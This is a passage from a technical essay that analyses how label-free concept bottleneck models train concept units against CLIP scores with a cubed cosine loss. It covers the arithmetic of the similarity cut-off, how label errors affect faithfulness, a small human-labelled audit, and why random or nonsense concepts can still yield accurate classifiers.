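31.50 / (11.182 × 4.062) ≈ 0.69.

The plain correlation, which uses the standardised rows without cubing, is only 0.63. Nearly all of the cubed similarity comes from image 1, where the unit is right. The mistake on image 2 barely changes the sum and lowers the similarity mainly by increasing the norm of the unit's column.

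A second unit responds equally to images 1, 2 and 3. Its standardised values are 1 on these and −1 on the other three, and cubing leaves them unchanged. The similarity is

(11.180 − 2 × 0.089 + 3 × 0.089) / (11.182 × 2.449) ≈ 0.41,

compared with a plain correlation of 0.45. After training, Oikarinen and colleagues delete every unit whose similarity on the validation images is below 0.45. The first unit would pass and the second would fail. The first unit still gives an uncrested bird the same "crest" score as the crested one.

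The same numbers apply to an example in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025). Its six pictures show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a neuron responds to the three pets. The neuron scores 0.41 when named "cat", which makes it the second unit above, 0.64 when named "dog" and 1 when named "pet". The cubed cosine therefore ranks the names correctly, but with a cut-off of 0.45 the neuron would still pass as a "dog" unit.

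That paper also tests ranking. It runs two checks on 18 measures of agreement, one that deletes half of a concept's labels at random and one that adds extra labels. A reliable measure's score should fall in both cases. Correlation and cosine similarity pass, but the common practice of looking only at a neuron's top images fails because it doesn't distinguish "pet" from "animal". The paper describes passing as necessary but not sufficient. It also treats the measure and the source of the concept labels as separate choices, so a sound measure can't make up for a bad CLIP target.

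For rare concepts in large datasets, the cut-off is more lenient than the six images suggest. If a target is high on 100 of 10,000 photographs and equally low on the rest, a unit that responds to those 100 and to 380 others has a similarity of √(100/480) ≈ 0.46, so it passes even though nearly four in five of its responses are wrong. A unit that responds to only 21 of the 100 and to no others also passes, at √(21/100) ≈ 0.46. Real scores are graded rather than on or off, so these figures only indicate how much disagreement the cut-off can allow.

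### Where the cut-off comes from

Oikarinen and colleagues chose the 0.45 cut-off by hand, as "a good indicator of a neuron being interpretable". CLIP-Dissect has a cut-off with a clearer basis. Two people rated how well the names of 500 neurons fitted the ten images that activated each neuron most, with 1 for a good fit, 0.5 for a partial one and 0 for a poor one. Oikarinen and Weng then picked 0.16, the lowest cut-off at which the neurons above it had an average rating of at least 0.75. The neurons below it averaged 0.53. These ratings don't support 0.45, because the 0.16 cut-off is a SoftWPMI value, which is on a different scale from the cubed cosine.

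The names also don't describe the full range of a neuron's responses. Oikarinen and Weng looked beyond the images that activated each neuron most and found that the names still fitted the top 0.1% quite well. In the top 1% to 5%, many images were only slightly related to the name, although names for colours fitted better than names for complex concepts.

For CIFAR-10, the 0.45 cut-off removed the units for "a bed", "a coffee mug", "a crew", "a house" and "a wheel". Removing the first four makes sense, since CIFAR-10 consists of animals and vehicles. But its cars and trucks have wheels, and the cut-off kept the unit for "four wheels", which received one of the largest weights for "automobile". A unit can evidently fail the cut-off because CLIP's scores for its exact phrase are hard to reproduce from the backbone's features, even if the images show what the phrase describes.

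Classification accuracy does not help choose the cut-off, because this filter affects accuracy as little as the other filters do. A developer who has labelled a few images for some of the concepts could instead follow Oikarinen and Weng's procedure to find the similarity at which the units start to match the labels.

### What agreement guarantees

A similarity of exactly 1 has a precise meaning. The two cubed columns then point in the same direction, so q̄³ = c · P̄³ for some positive number c. Taking cube roots shows that q̄ is a positive multiple of P̄. Since both columns have a standard deviation of 1, they must be equal. Undoing the standardisation gives

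qᵢ = a · Pᵢ + b, with a > 0, for every image i.

The unit's scores on these images therefore match CLIP's up to a shift and a positive change of scale, so it ranks the images exactly as CLIP does. The formula guarantees nothing about new images, which is why the validation set matters.

Real units rarely come close to a similarity of 1 with CLIP. On CUB, a unit has 512 weights, one for each feature of the ResNet-18 backbone, and about 5,900 training images to match. It can copy CLIP perfectly only if CLIP's score is a weighted sum of those features. When the similarity is below 1, it doesn't determine which images the unit and CLIP disagree on.

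The shift b and the scale a are arbitrary, so the loss doesn't set a threshold above which the concept counts as present. After training, Oikarinen and colleagues standardise each unit's scores over the training images, which makes the average 0. Their explanations show a negative score as "NOT" followed by the concept. If five of six birds have crests of the same size and the sixth has none, the five score 0.45 and the sixth scores −2.24. But if all six have crests of different sizes, the birds with below-average crests get negative scores, and an explanation could list "NOT a crest" for a bird that has one.

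The loss compares images with one another, one concept at a time. It doesn't compare concepts on the same image, so scores of 2 for "crest" and 1 for "red belly" mean that the photograph stands out more among the others for its crest than for its belly, not that the crest is more visible or more certain. A unit can also be badly wrong on one photograph and still have a high similarity overall. A high similarity computed over thousands of x-rays therefore gives an auditor little reason to trust the explanation of a particular one.

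The loss also trains units to repeat CLIP's errors, such as giving the same high "crest" score to a cardinal with its crest in view (image 1) and one whose crest is behind a branch (image 2). Training would push a correct unit towards this error, because a unit that responds only to the visible crest has a similarity of 0.69 (by the arithmetic above with the two columns exchanged), compared with 1 for a unit that responds to both cardinals. Checking the similarity on validation images can't reveal the error, because CLIP also supplies the validation targets.

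The loss does not include the class labels or the final classifier, which Oikarinen and colleagues fit only after the concept layer is finished. So even perfect agreement with CLIP does not determine which concepts the classifier will use or what it will use them for.

### Alternatives to the cubed cosine

The most familiar alternative is the mean squared error. Tapli and colleagues use it to train a concept layer with a non-linear step, minimising

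L = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖ĉᵢ − cᵢ‖²,

where cᵢ contains the vision-language model's standardised scores for image i and ĉᵢ the concept layer's outputs. If the outputs were standardised as well, the error for one concept would equal 2(1 − r), where r is the correlation, and minimising it would be the same as maximising the correlation. But Tapli and colleagues leave the outputs as they are, so a unit also has to match the target's average and spread.

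Squared error has the useful side effect of keeping a unit's scores close to the average when the unit can follow its target only loosely. If the unit's correlation with the target is r, the best-fitting outputs have r times the target's spread. The cubed cosine ignores spread, and the label-free CBM then rescales all units to the same standard deviation, so a unit that barely passed the cut-off gives the classifier scores just as extreme as those of an excellent one. However, squared error puts less emphasis than the cubed cosine on the extreme images, where a concept is most likely to be clearly present or absent.

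Tapli and colleagues' accuracy figures don't show which loss is better, because their model differs from the label-free CBM in several other ways, including its non-linear layer and how its classifier is trained.

Srivastava and colleagues replace the graded target with the yes-or-no labels of an object detector and train the units with binary cross-entropy. For a label o, which is 0 or 1, and a unit's output g, the loss is

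−[o · ln σ(g) + (1 − o) · ln(1 − σ(g))],

where the function σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. This loss does fix a threshold, since an output of 0 corresponds to a probability of one half. It also lets a unit express doubt. If only image 1 has the label "crest" and the unit can't distinguish it from image 2, the loss is lowest when the unit gives both a probability of 50%. If it can't distinguish three images, the best value is 33%.

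These are probabilities that the detector would report the concept, so their accuracy depends on the detector's. VLG-CBM can also introduce errors because it labels each cropped training image as showing only the concept in its box. For example, a crop around a tanager's black wings may include part of its red belly but still be labeled as not showing a red belly.

All of these losses treat the concepts separately. *Concept-wise Attention for Fine-grained Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) argues that this wastes information about which concepts exclude each other. A belly that is entirely red isn't yellow, so a high score for one colour should count against the other. For each image, the paper's contrastive loss trains the model to score the concepts that apply higher, as a group, than those that don't. This constrains the individual image in a way the cubed cosine does not, but it requires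 knowing which concepts apply to each image.

Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, apply the cubed cosine across concepts instead of across images. Their model has one concept layer for images and another for texts, such as class names. The image layer learns from a detector's yes-or-no labels. For the text layer, they use a language model to compute how similar a text is to every concept, then apply the cubed cosine across the concepts for that text. "Cardinal" should thus score higher for "crest" than for "webbed feet", but how its "crest" score compares with another species' no longer affects the loss. The formula looks almost identical but gives a different guarantee, so someone auditing a model has to check whether the cosine runs across images or across concepts.

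### The same loss in a sparse autoencoder

Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, use the cubed cosine to add named units to a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts a model's internal features into a long list of units, only a few of which are active at a time, and then reconstructs the features from them. The autoencoder's own units have no names at first, and many are hard to interpret or useless for controlling the model. Kulkarni and colleagues kept 30,000 of the 65,536 units and added new ones for concepts that those units didn't cover.

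Training computes the loss on batches of 4,096 images rather than on the whole training set, which makes rare concepts harder to learn. If one image in 10,000 shows a concept, about two thirds of the batches contain no example of it. Standardising still rescales CLIP's scores to a standard deviation of 1, however little they differ, so in those batches the unit trains on differences unrelated to the concept's presence.

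Kulkarni and colleagues evaluated the units with CLIP-Dissect's SoftWPMI score and a steering test. In the steering test, they set one unit to a high value, passed the reconstructed features to LLaVA and asked it what the image showed. They then measured how close its one-word answer was to the unit's concept. The steering figures below are from the version that sets all other units to zero.

| Units | CLIP-Dissect score | Steering score |
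|---|---|---|
| Original units, removed | 0.084 | 0.144 |
| Original units, kept | 0.238 | 0.263 |
| Named units trained with the cubed loss | 0.323 | 0.231 |

The named units agree best with CLIP but steer the model slightly less well than the original units that Kulkarni and colleagues kept. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because they chose those original units partly for their steering scores. Still, it shows that a unit can agree with CLIP about a concept without giving equally good control over it.

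The CLIP-Dissect score is also a weaker test of the units' names than it appears. Kulkarni and colleagues define it as a unit's similarity to the best-matching concept on a list, so a unit trained as "crest" could score well by matching "beak". They evaluated with a larger CLIP model than they trained with, which guards against quirks of the smaller model but not against mistakes that both models make.

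### Other losses called "consistency"

Several papers use "consistency" for losses that don't compare a concept unit with its CLIP target. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) applies the term to class predictions. Its method multiplies the image embedding v and the class-name embeddings T by a matrix A with one column per concept, and computes class probabilities from the results. One term of the loss penalises differences between these probabilities and those that CLIP computes directly.

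The consistency loss alone can't give the concepts their meaning. The new class similarities are v A Aᵀ Tᵀ, so any matrix for which A Aᵀ is the identity reproduces CLIP's predictions exactly, whatever its columns are named. A separate matching term, based on the concepts' text embeddings, links the columns to their names.

*Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) trains two concept layers, one for broad categories such as "dog" and one for specific classes such as "Tibetan mastiff". Both layers learn from CLIP through the cubed cosine. A "visual consistency" loss encourages the two layers to rely on the same regions of the image, and a "semantic consistency" loss discourages contradictory predictions, such as "cat" together with "golden retriever".

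With the semantic loss, the two predictions agreed on 89.6% of CUB photographs, up from 87.5%. But the share of specific predictions that belonged to the correct broad category rose only from 84.0% to 84.3%, so most of the added agreement didn't come from better species predictions. The visual loss has a similar limitation, because two layers that both rely on snow in the background satisfy it perfectly.

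*Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents BotCL, a system that discovers a fixed number of unnamed concepts while it learns to classify, without using CLIP or a list of concepts. Its consistency loss takes the images in which a concept is more active than average and rewards similarity between the features of the regions where the concept was found. A concept that always picks out yellow heads would do well, as would one that always picks out wire fences. A person has to look at the images afterwards to name each concept.

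## Judging the trained units against true concepts

Agreement with CLIP doesn't reveal CLIP's mistakes, so an auditor has to compare a unit's scores with the true concept values. Schmalwasser and colleagues define a good concept layer by this comparison, work out when errors in machine-made labels spoil the layer, and test several sources of labels on images whose concepts are known exactly.

### The definition of a faithful concept layer

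For a backbone f and a concept layer π with weights θ, Schmalwasser and colleagues call the layer faithful if its weights minimise

J(θ) = E[ L(π(f(x)), c) ].

Here x is an image, c is the list of its true concept values, and L is a loss that grows as the scores move away from those values. E is the average over the task's images.

The definition requires the best available weights, which may still give poor scores. If the backbone's features contain no information about crests, for example, the layer can do no better than give every bird the same score, and a layer that does so counts as faithful. An auditor therefore also needs to know how large the remaining error is.

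### When label errors change what a unit learns

A developer who lacks the true concept values c\* trains on machine-made values c̃ instead. The weights that fit c̃ best may or may not also fit c\* best.

The analysis assumes a linear concept layer and a loss that suits its output, such as squared error for plain scores or binary cross-entropy for probabilities. For both, the gradient on one image (the direction in which changing the weights increases the loss fastest) has the same form, up to a positive constant:

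(ĉ(x) − c) ⊗ f(x),

where ĉ(x) contains the layer's scores. The symbol ⊗ stands for the outer product, a table with a row for each concept and a column for each feature. Each entry multiplies the error on one concept by the value of one feature.

Training on the machine-made labels ends when the average of (ĉ − c̃) ⊗ f is zero. To see whether these weights are also best for the true labels, split the true error into two parts:

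ĉ − c\* = (ĉ − c̃) + (c̃ − c\*).

The first part contributes nothing to the average gradient, because training has already brought it to zero. The gradient of the true loss is therefore proportional to

E[ (c̃(x) − c\*(x)) ⊗ f(x) ].

If δₖ is the label error on concept k, the layer is faithful exactly when E[δₖ fⱼ] = 0 for every concept k and every feature j. This happens if the labels are correct, or if their errors are orthogonal to the features, meaning that the products δₖ fⱼ average to zero.

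The result also requires that training reaches the minimum of a loss with no penalty on large weights, and that the averages cover the whole distribution of images rather than a finite training set. Under these conditions the loss is convex, so a zero gradient means that no other weights would give a lower loss.

VLG-CBM's binary cross-entropy is a loss of this type. The label-free CBM's cubed cosine isn't the likelihood of any label, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Schmalwasser and colleagues count both models as generalised linear models because both have linear concept layers, and they list the cubed cosine as one way of producing labels. But Oikarinen and colleagues use it as the training loss, and so do Javadi, Oikarinen and colleagues (2026), in *CI-CBM*, for a version of the label-free CBM that learns new classes over time.

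Repeating the derivation for the cubed cosine gives a similar condition. The label error becomes the difference between CLIP's column and the true column after both are standardised, cubed and scaled to length one. It must be orthogonal to the changes that adjusting each weight would cause in the unit's own column. Those changes grow roughly with the square of the unit's standardised score, so an error on an image with a score of 2 counts about 16 times as much as one on an image with a score of 0.5. This loss isn't convex either, so meeting the condition wouldn't prove that the weights are the best.

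### A worked example with boats and water

Schmalwasser and colleagues illustrate systematic error with a model that predicts a boat whenever it detects water. Suppose there are 100 photographs and the backbone has two features, one that equals 1 when a photograph shows water and another that equals 1 when it shows a hull.

| Photographs | Number | Water | Hull | True "boat" | CLIP's "boat" | Error |
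|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat on water | 40 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Boat on land | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Water, no boat | 30 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Neither | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A unit with a weight of 1 on water and 0 on hull reproduces CLIP's labels exactly. Its training loss is zero, although it is wrong about boats in 40 of the 100 photographs. The gradient of the true loss is 30/100 = 0.30 for the water weight and −10/100 = −0.10 for the hull weight. To detect boats better, the unit would need less weight on water and more on hull, but training won't change the weights because the training loss is already at its minimum. More photographs wouldn't help, since CLIP would make the same mistake on them.

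Now suppose that the developer has the true labels, but a quarter of them, chosen at random, have been flipped. A photograph of a boat has the label 1 with probability 0.75, and any other photograph has it with probability 0.25. The expected label is therefore

0.25 + 0.5 × boat.

Given enough photographs and a constant term, the best-fitting unit outputs 0.75 for boats and 0.25 for everything else. A threshold at 0.5 then classifies every photograph correctly.

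Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute this robustness to random errors being uncorrelated with the features and cancelling out, but that can't be the whole reason. A flip can only lower a boat's label or raise a non-boat's label, so the error averages −0.25 on boats and +0.25 elsewhere, and its correlation with the true concept is −0.5. The gradient for the hull weight is −0.125, further from zero than the −0.10 that CLIP's errors produced. The unit also isn't strictly faithful, because it outputs 0.75 where the true value is 1.

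The flips do little harm because they only narrow the gap in expected label between photographs with boats and those without. Once we know whether a photograph shows a boat, water doesn't change the expected label, so using water as a further cue wouldn't help the unit predict the label.

But a narrower gap is harder to learn from limited data. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, randomly flipped the human labels used to train ordinary CBMs. On CUB, flipping 20% of the labels lowered concept accuracy from 96.5% to 91.6% and species accuracy from 74.3% to 50.4%. Flipping 40% lowered them to 85.4% and 4.0%. At the 40% rate, the expected label is 0.6 when the concept is present and 0.4 when it is absent, and CUB has fewer than 6,000 training photographs for learning that difference. The network may also have memorised some of the wrong labels, which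 is harder for a single linear layer on a fixed backbone. The training loss also matters. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that its own loss often preserved the quality of the concept scores much better than binary cross-entropy when 10% to 40% of the labels were flipped.

### An experiment with known concepts

*Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) introduces Elements, a dataset for testing explanation methods on images whose contents are fully known. A program draws simple objects and controls their colour, shape, texture, size and position. The simple version has three colours, four shapes and three textures, giving ten concepts and 36 combinations, such as "red striped square".

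Schmalwasser and colleagues trained a backbone on Elements images containing several objects, froze it, and built CBMs that classify images of a single object. They trained label-free CBMs on three kinds of targets: true labels with 25% flipped at random, CLIP's scores, and scores from DINOv3, an image model used here with a text encoder. They also trained a VLG-CBM on Grounding DINO's labels.

Each model's predictions were evaluated with two final classifiers. One was trained on the model's own concept scores, as usual. The other, the oracle classifier, applies the correct rule for turning true concepts into classes. It can't adapt to a "red" unit that responds to squares, so it works only if each score measures the concept it is named after.

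| Source of training labels | Agreement with those labels | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy, trained classifier | Task accuracy, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, 25% flipped | 75% | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 79% | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 85% | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO (VLG-CBM) | 74% | 85% | 100% | 4% |

Task accuracy with the trained classifier is nearly perfect in every row, so it can't show how well the units match the true concepts. Agreement with the training labels is misleading because it is higher for the CLIP-trained units than for the units trained on flipped labels, even though the CLIP-trained units are far less accurate. The units trained on flipped labels agree with those labels only 75% of the time because a quarter of the labels are wrong.

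The oracle can classify images well from units with low concept accuracy. The DINOv3-trained units are 58% accurate, below the 70% that always answering "absent" would achieve on these ten concepts, yet the oracle classifies 78% of images correctly from them. A correct classification requires the right colour, shape and texture, so the oracle would need about 92% accuracy on each if the errors were independent. It probably uses the graded scores, so that "red" only has to score higher than "green" and "blue". If so, many of these units order the options correctly but have a badly placed threshold, which the cubed cosine does not fix.

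VLG-CBM has the opposite problem. Grounding DINO labelled "triangle" and "blue" perfectly but had trouble detecting other concepts. A unit that almost always outputs "absent" is correct most of the time, but it gives the oracle almost no information to choose with. The oracle's accuracy is 4%, barely above the chance level of 1 in 36 (2.8%).

### How far the results carry over

Elements consists of geometric shapes on white backgrounds, which look very different from the photographs these models were trained on. Schmalwasser and colleagues blame this difference for Grounding DINO's failures. The size of the errors on Elements is therefore a poor guide to CLIP's errors on photographs. Those have other causes, such as CLIP inferring a bird's parts from its species.

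Human labels on other datasets nevertheless show a similar gap between task performance and concept quality. In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole and colleagues gave all models the datasets' own concept lists and reported the AUC of the concept scores, where 0.5 is chance, and the F1 score on the task.

| Dataset | Concept AUC, label-free CBM | Concept AUC, fully labelled CBM | Task F1, label-free CBM | Task F1, fully labelled CBM |
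|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| CelebA | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Skin lesions | 0.56 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| CUB | 0.45 | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.69 |

On CUB, the two models identify species about equally well, but the label-free CBM's concept scores are slightly worse than chance. The group's earlier paper, *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, reports an even lower AUC of 0.25 for the same method on CUB, but the two figures are probably not comparable. An AUC of 0.25 would normally mean that the units tend to respond to the absence of their concepts. But if the earlier figure is the area under the precision-recall curve, a useless unit would score about 0.20, the share of positive labels.

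Two of the other measures that Schmalwasser and colleagues propose are hard to rely on. The first is the cosine similarity between a unit's weights and reference weights learned from true labels. The similarity is 0.96 for a different kind of concept layer trained on true labels, but only 0.02 for the label-free CBM trained on flipped labels, whose concept accuracy is 98%. The models trained on machine-made labels score between 0.02 and 0.05, so the measure doesn't separate good units from bad ones. A good unit can score low because different weights can produce the same outputs. For example, suppose two features always have the same value. If one unit uses only the first feature and another uses only the second, with the same weight, their outputs match on every image, but the cosine similarity between their weights is 0.

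The second measure is the absolute correlation between label errors and backbone features. On Elements, it averages 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3. Schmalwasser and colleagues conclude that Grounding DINO is the preferable source of labels by this criterion. However, the oracle's results were by far the worst with Grounding DINO's units and the best of the three with DINOv3's.

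They also report that randomly flipping 40% of the labels produces no significant correlations beyond the expected false alarms, on either Elements or CUB. This is puzzling because, by the same arithmetic as in the boat example, the resulting label errors on Elements should have a correlation of about −0.6 with the true concept. Any feature that tracks the concept should then correlate with the errors about 0.6 times as strongly as with the concept.

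### The circularity of checking CLIP with CLIP

Developers who train on CLIP targets usually have no true labels to test against, so they often use CLIP for the evaluation too. The label-free CBM's cut-off and the CLIP-Dissect score that Kulkarni and colleagues report both use CLIP this way. The "boat" unit that detects water would pass the cut-off.

If CLIP's yes-or-no labels are wrong on a share e of the images, and a unit disagrees with those labels on a share d, the unit's error rate lies between |e − d| and e + d. Comparing the unit with CLIP gives d, but finding e requires true labels. On Elements, the CLIP-trained units disagreed with CLIP's labels 21% of the time and were wrong 44% of the time, so CLIP's labels must have been wrong at least 23% of the time.

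The problem is less severe if the model being tested never learned from CLIP. *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes such a model and compares its top concepts for each image with CLIP's. The normalised mutual information between them, which can range from 0 to 1, is between 0.68 and 0.71 for three backbones. The paper presents this as a sign that the method detects the key concepts.

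Agreement between separately trained models is some evidence that their concepts are correct, but the models can share a mistake. This model learned from class labels, and CLIP tends to infer concepts from the class, so both could predict "crest" for a cardinal whose crest is hidden. Mutual information also ignores concept names, so it would still be high if one model consistently predicted "blue" where the other predicted "red". A second vision-language model, such as the SigLIP model that Javadi and colleagues use instead of CLIP to produce targets, would have a similar weakness if used to evaluate the concepts.

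### An audit with a small human-labelled sample

A few hundred human-labeled images are enough for a useful audit, though far too few to train a large network. The images should come from the setting where the model will be used, and none should have been used in training. Annotators should see the image but not CLIP's score or the species name. Otherwise, they may label a cardinal as crested because they know cardinals have crests, even if the crest isn't visible.

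Random sampling yields too few examples of rare concepts. If 5% of the birds have a crest, 200 random photographs will contain only about ten crested birds. The auditor can draw more photographs from crested species, including some in which the crest is hidden. To estimate overall accuracy, the auditor can then weight each photograph by the inverse of its chance of being drawn.

Researchers should report the results for each concept, starting with those that have the largest weights in the final classifier, because an average can hide the failures that matter most. In Park and colleagues' experiment with 40% of the labels flipped, most of the damage was to about 23% of the concepts. Accuracy was 39.6% on these and 98.6% on the others, for an average of 85%. For 189 of the 200 species, the five most influential concepts were all in the damaged group.

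For each concept, the AUC measures how well the unit ranks images, and accuracy shows whether its threshold is in the right place. Accuracy needs a baseline because only about 20% of CUB's attribute labels are positive, so a unit that always predicts "absent" would be right 80% of the time on average. It also needs a margin of error, because an accuracy of 80% measured on 100 random images is compatible with a true value between about 72% and 88%.

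Scoring CLIP on the same images shows whether a fault comes from the targets or from the unit's failure to learn them.

The last step is to look for patterns in the errors. The auditor should compare images that have the same true label, because even random flips correlate with the true concept. Among the 50 photographs without a boat in the example above, CLIP is wrong on all 30 that show water and on none of the 20 that don't. With random flips, the error rate would be about 25% in both groups.

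The same comparison is possible with the backbone's features, but it takes more labels. With 100 images, chance alone produces an average absolute correlation of about 0.08, half of what Schmalwasser and colleagues measured for CLIP on Elements. Testing 512 features at the usual 5% level would produce about 26 false positives per concept, so the auditor has to correct for the number of tests, as they did. With a small sample, testing a few things that a person can name, such as the species, the background and the other concepts, is more practical. If the "boat" unit's errors correlate with the presence of water, the auditor also learns what the unit detects instead of boats.

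## Testing whether the classifier needs the named concepts

In another test, which needs no human labels, a developer retrains the model in the same way with a list of meaningless concepts and compares the accuracy. If a bird classifier identifies species as well with "jurisprudential" and "hboxpfschan" as with "crest" and "red belly", its accuracy is no evidence that it needs concepts with those meanings. Several groups have tried this on CBMs, and the accuracy often barely changes.

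### The sparse final classifier

Once the label-free CBM's concept layer is finished, Oikarinen and colleagues choose the final classifier's weights V and constants b to minimise

Σᵢ CE(V c(xᵢ) + b, yᵢ) + λ [ α Σ |v| + (1 − α) ½ Σ v² ].

Here c(xᵢ) contains the concept scores of image i, yᵢ is its class, and CE is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. The bracketed term is the elastic-net penalty, which sums the absolute values and the squares of all the weights v.

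With α = 0.99, nearly all of the penalty comes from the weights' absolute values, and this part sets some weights to exactly zero. Shrinking a weight from 0.02 to 0.01 reduces this part by as much as shrinking one from 1.02 to 1.01, so even a tiny weight stays nonzero only if it improves the classification enough. A penalty on squared weights alone would leave many tiny weights in place because it barely penalises them.

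The setting λ controls how many weights are nonzero. Oikarinen and colleagues chose it so that each class has 25 to 35 nonzero weights, a level at which they found the model still interpretable and accurate. On ImageNet, that leaves 34,550 of about 4.5 million weights, or 0.8%. On CUB, where the model has only 211 concepts, it leaves about one in seven.

### How two linear layers become one

The concept scores are c = W f, where f contains the backbone's features, so the class scores are

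V (W f) + b = (V W) f + b.

The product V W is a matrix, so the model is a linear classifier on the backbone's features. Standardising the concept scores before applying V only changes the scales and constants. If a developer replaces the concept list, W changes, but retraining can often produce a new V that gives the same product.

Suppose there are two features and the best score for "cardinal" is 3f₁ + f₂. Two models each have a "crest" unit and a "red belly" unit, but compute these units differently.

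| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| "Crest" unit | f₁ + f₂ | f₁ |
| "Red belly" unit | f₁ − f₂ | f₁ + f₂ |
| Cardinal score | 2 × crest + 1 × red belly | 2 × crest + 1 × red belly |
| Written out | 2(f₁ + f₂) + 1(f₁ − f₂) = 3f₁ + f₂ | 2(f₁) + 1(f₁ + f₂) = 3f₁ + f₂ |

On a photograph with f₁ = 2 and f₂ = 1, both models give the cardinal a score of 7. Model A attributes 6 points to the crest and 1 to the red belly, while model B attributes 4 to the crest and 3 to the belly. At least one of these explanations must be wrong about the bird. Accuracy tests can't show which, because the models make the same prediction on every image, and those predictions would stay the same if the units had unrelated names.

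Tapli and colleagues call this the linearity problem and write that such a model bypasses its concept bottleneck, which slightly overstates the problem. The prediction still passes through the concept scores, and changing the "crest" score by hand would change the prediction. But many different sets of units support the same prediction, so a model can be accurate without using the set whose names are right.

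The argument requires that the concept layer have enough independent units to preserve the information the classifier uses, and that the classifier be free to combine them. If the second unit in model A were a copy of the first, no choice of weights would produce 3f₁ + f₂.

A strong sparsity penalty can break the second condition. Suppose the classifier may use only one unit for the cardinal, and that f₁ and f₂ are uncorrelated and vary equally. Model A's best choice is 2(f₁ + f₂), which accounts for 80% of the variance of the ideal score. Model B can use 3f₁, which accounts for 90%. The choice of units now affects accuracy, but model B is more accurate because f₁ is close to the ideal score, whether or not f₁ has anything to do with crests.

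### How many random units are enough

In 2023, researchers had already noticed that randomly chosen concepts approach the accuracy of carefully chosen ones as the list grows. Srivastava and colleagues proved a theorem in their VLG-CBM paper that helps explain this. They consider a concept layer that has had no training at all, with k units whose weights come from a standard normal distribution. Let w·f + b be any class score computed directly from d features. The best linear approximation to it from the k random units has an expected squared error of at most

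λ_max (1 − k/d) ‖w‖² if k < d, and 0 if k ≥ d.

The factor λ_max is the largest variance that the features have in any direction.

The proof starts from the fact that the k random units can reproduce only the part of w that lies in the k-dimensional space they span. Because this space is randomly oriented, by symmetry it contains on average k/d of the squared length of w. λ_max limits the error from omitting the rest. Once there are as many random units as features, they almost certainly span the whole feature space, and the classifier can undo the random mixing exactly.

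A comparison of published models shows how often this happens. It includes three models from *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026). The paper's own model, M-CBM, takes its concepts from the backbone. A sparse autoencoder splits the backbone's features into units, and GPT-4.1 names the units from example images, then labels about a thousand images per concept.

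| Model | Dataset | Concept units | Backbone features | Units per feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free CBM (2023) | CIFAR-10 | 128 | 1,024 | 0.13 |
| Label-free CBM (2023) | CUB | 211 | 512 | 0.41 |
| Label-free CBM (2023) | CIFAR-100 | 824 | 1,024 | 0.80 |
| Label-free CBM (2023) | Places365 (scenes) | 2,202 | 2,048 | 1.08 |
| Label-free CBM (2023) | ImageNet | 4,505 | 2,048 | 2.20 |
| M-CBM | Skin lesions | 73 | 2,048 | 0.04 |
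| M-CBM | CUB | 278 | 512 | 0.54 |
| M-CBM | ImageNet | 2,648 | 2,048 | 1.29 |

On ImageNet and Places365, the concept layers have more units than the backbone has features. If the units are independent, a classifier without a sparsity penalty can recover everything in the backbone. The CUB models have fewer units than backbone features, and for 211 random units the theorem only guarantees that the error is at most 59% of λ_max ‖w‖², though the real error may be much smaller. De Santis and colleagues cite earlier studies in which about half as many concepts as features were enough to preserve accuracy.

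The required number drops if the features don't use all of their dimensions. Suppose a backbone has three features, but the third always equals the sum of the first two. Two independent units are then enough to recover all three. Schmalwasser and colleagues generalise this to features that lie in an m-dimensional subspace, so that f = Uz for some list z of m numbers. If P contains the weights of K random units, their scores are

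c = P U z.

When K ≥ m, the matrix PU almost certainly has m linearly independent columns, so its pseudoinverse (PU)⁺ recovers z = (PU)⁺ c. The features are then f = U (PU)⁺ c, and applying the original classifier to them gives exactly the original predictions. This construction needs only m random units for a perfect match, whereas Srivastava and colleagues needed d.

This may well apply to CUB, where the backbone learned to recognise the same 200 species. If every photograph's features equalled the average for its species, the features would span at most 200 dimensions, and 211 random units would be enough. This case is idealised, because real features vary within a species.

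Schmalwasser and colleagues also consider features on a curved surface of m dimensions. The number of random units needed to approximately preserve distances on the surface grows in proportion to m, but only with the logarithm of d. However, recovering the features may then require a nonlinear classifier, which the label-free CBM does not have. The exact result for a linear classifier covers only flat surfaces.

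Neither proof assumes a sparse classifier. The weights that undo a random mixture usually involve all of the units, but the label-free CBM allows only about 30 units per class.

### Experiments with nonsense concepts

Tapli and colleagues tested linear CBMs on ImageNet100, using as concepts the Roman-law terms and random letter strings from their entropy check. The CBMs reached more than 85% accuracy with either list, compared with 91.3% for a linear classifier trained directly on the ResNet-50 features. The two linear layers collapse into one, which explains the high accuracy well, since the 2,500 random strings outnumber the 2,048 features.

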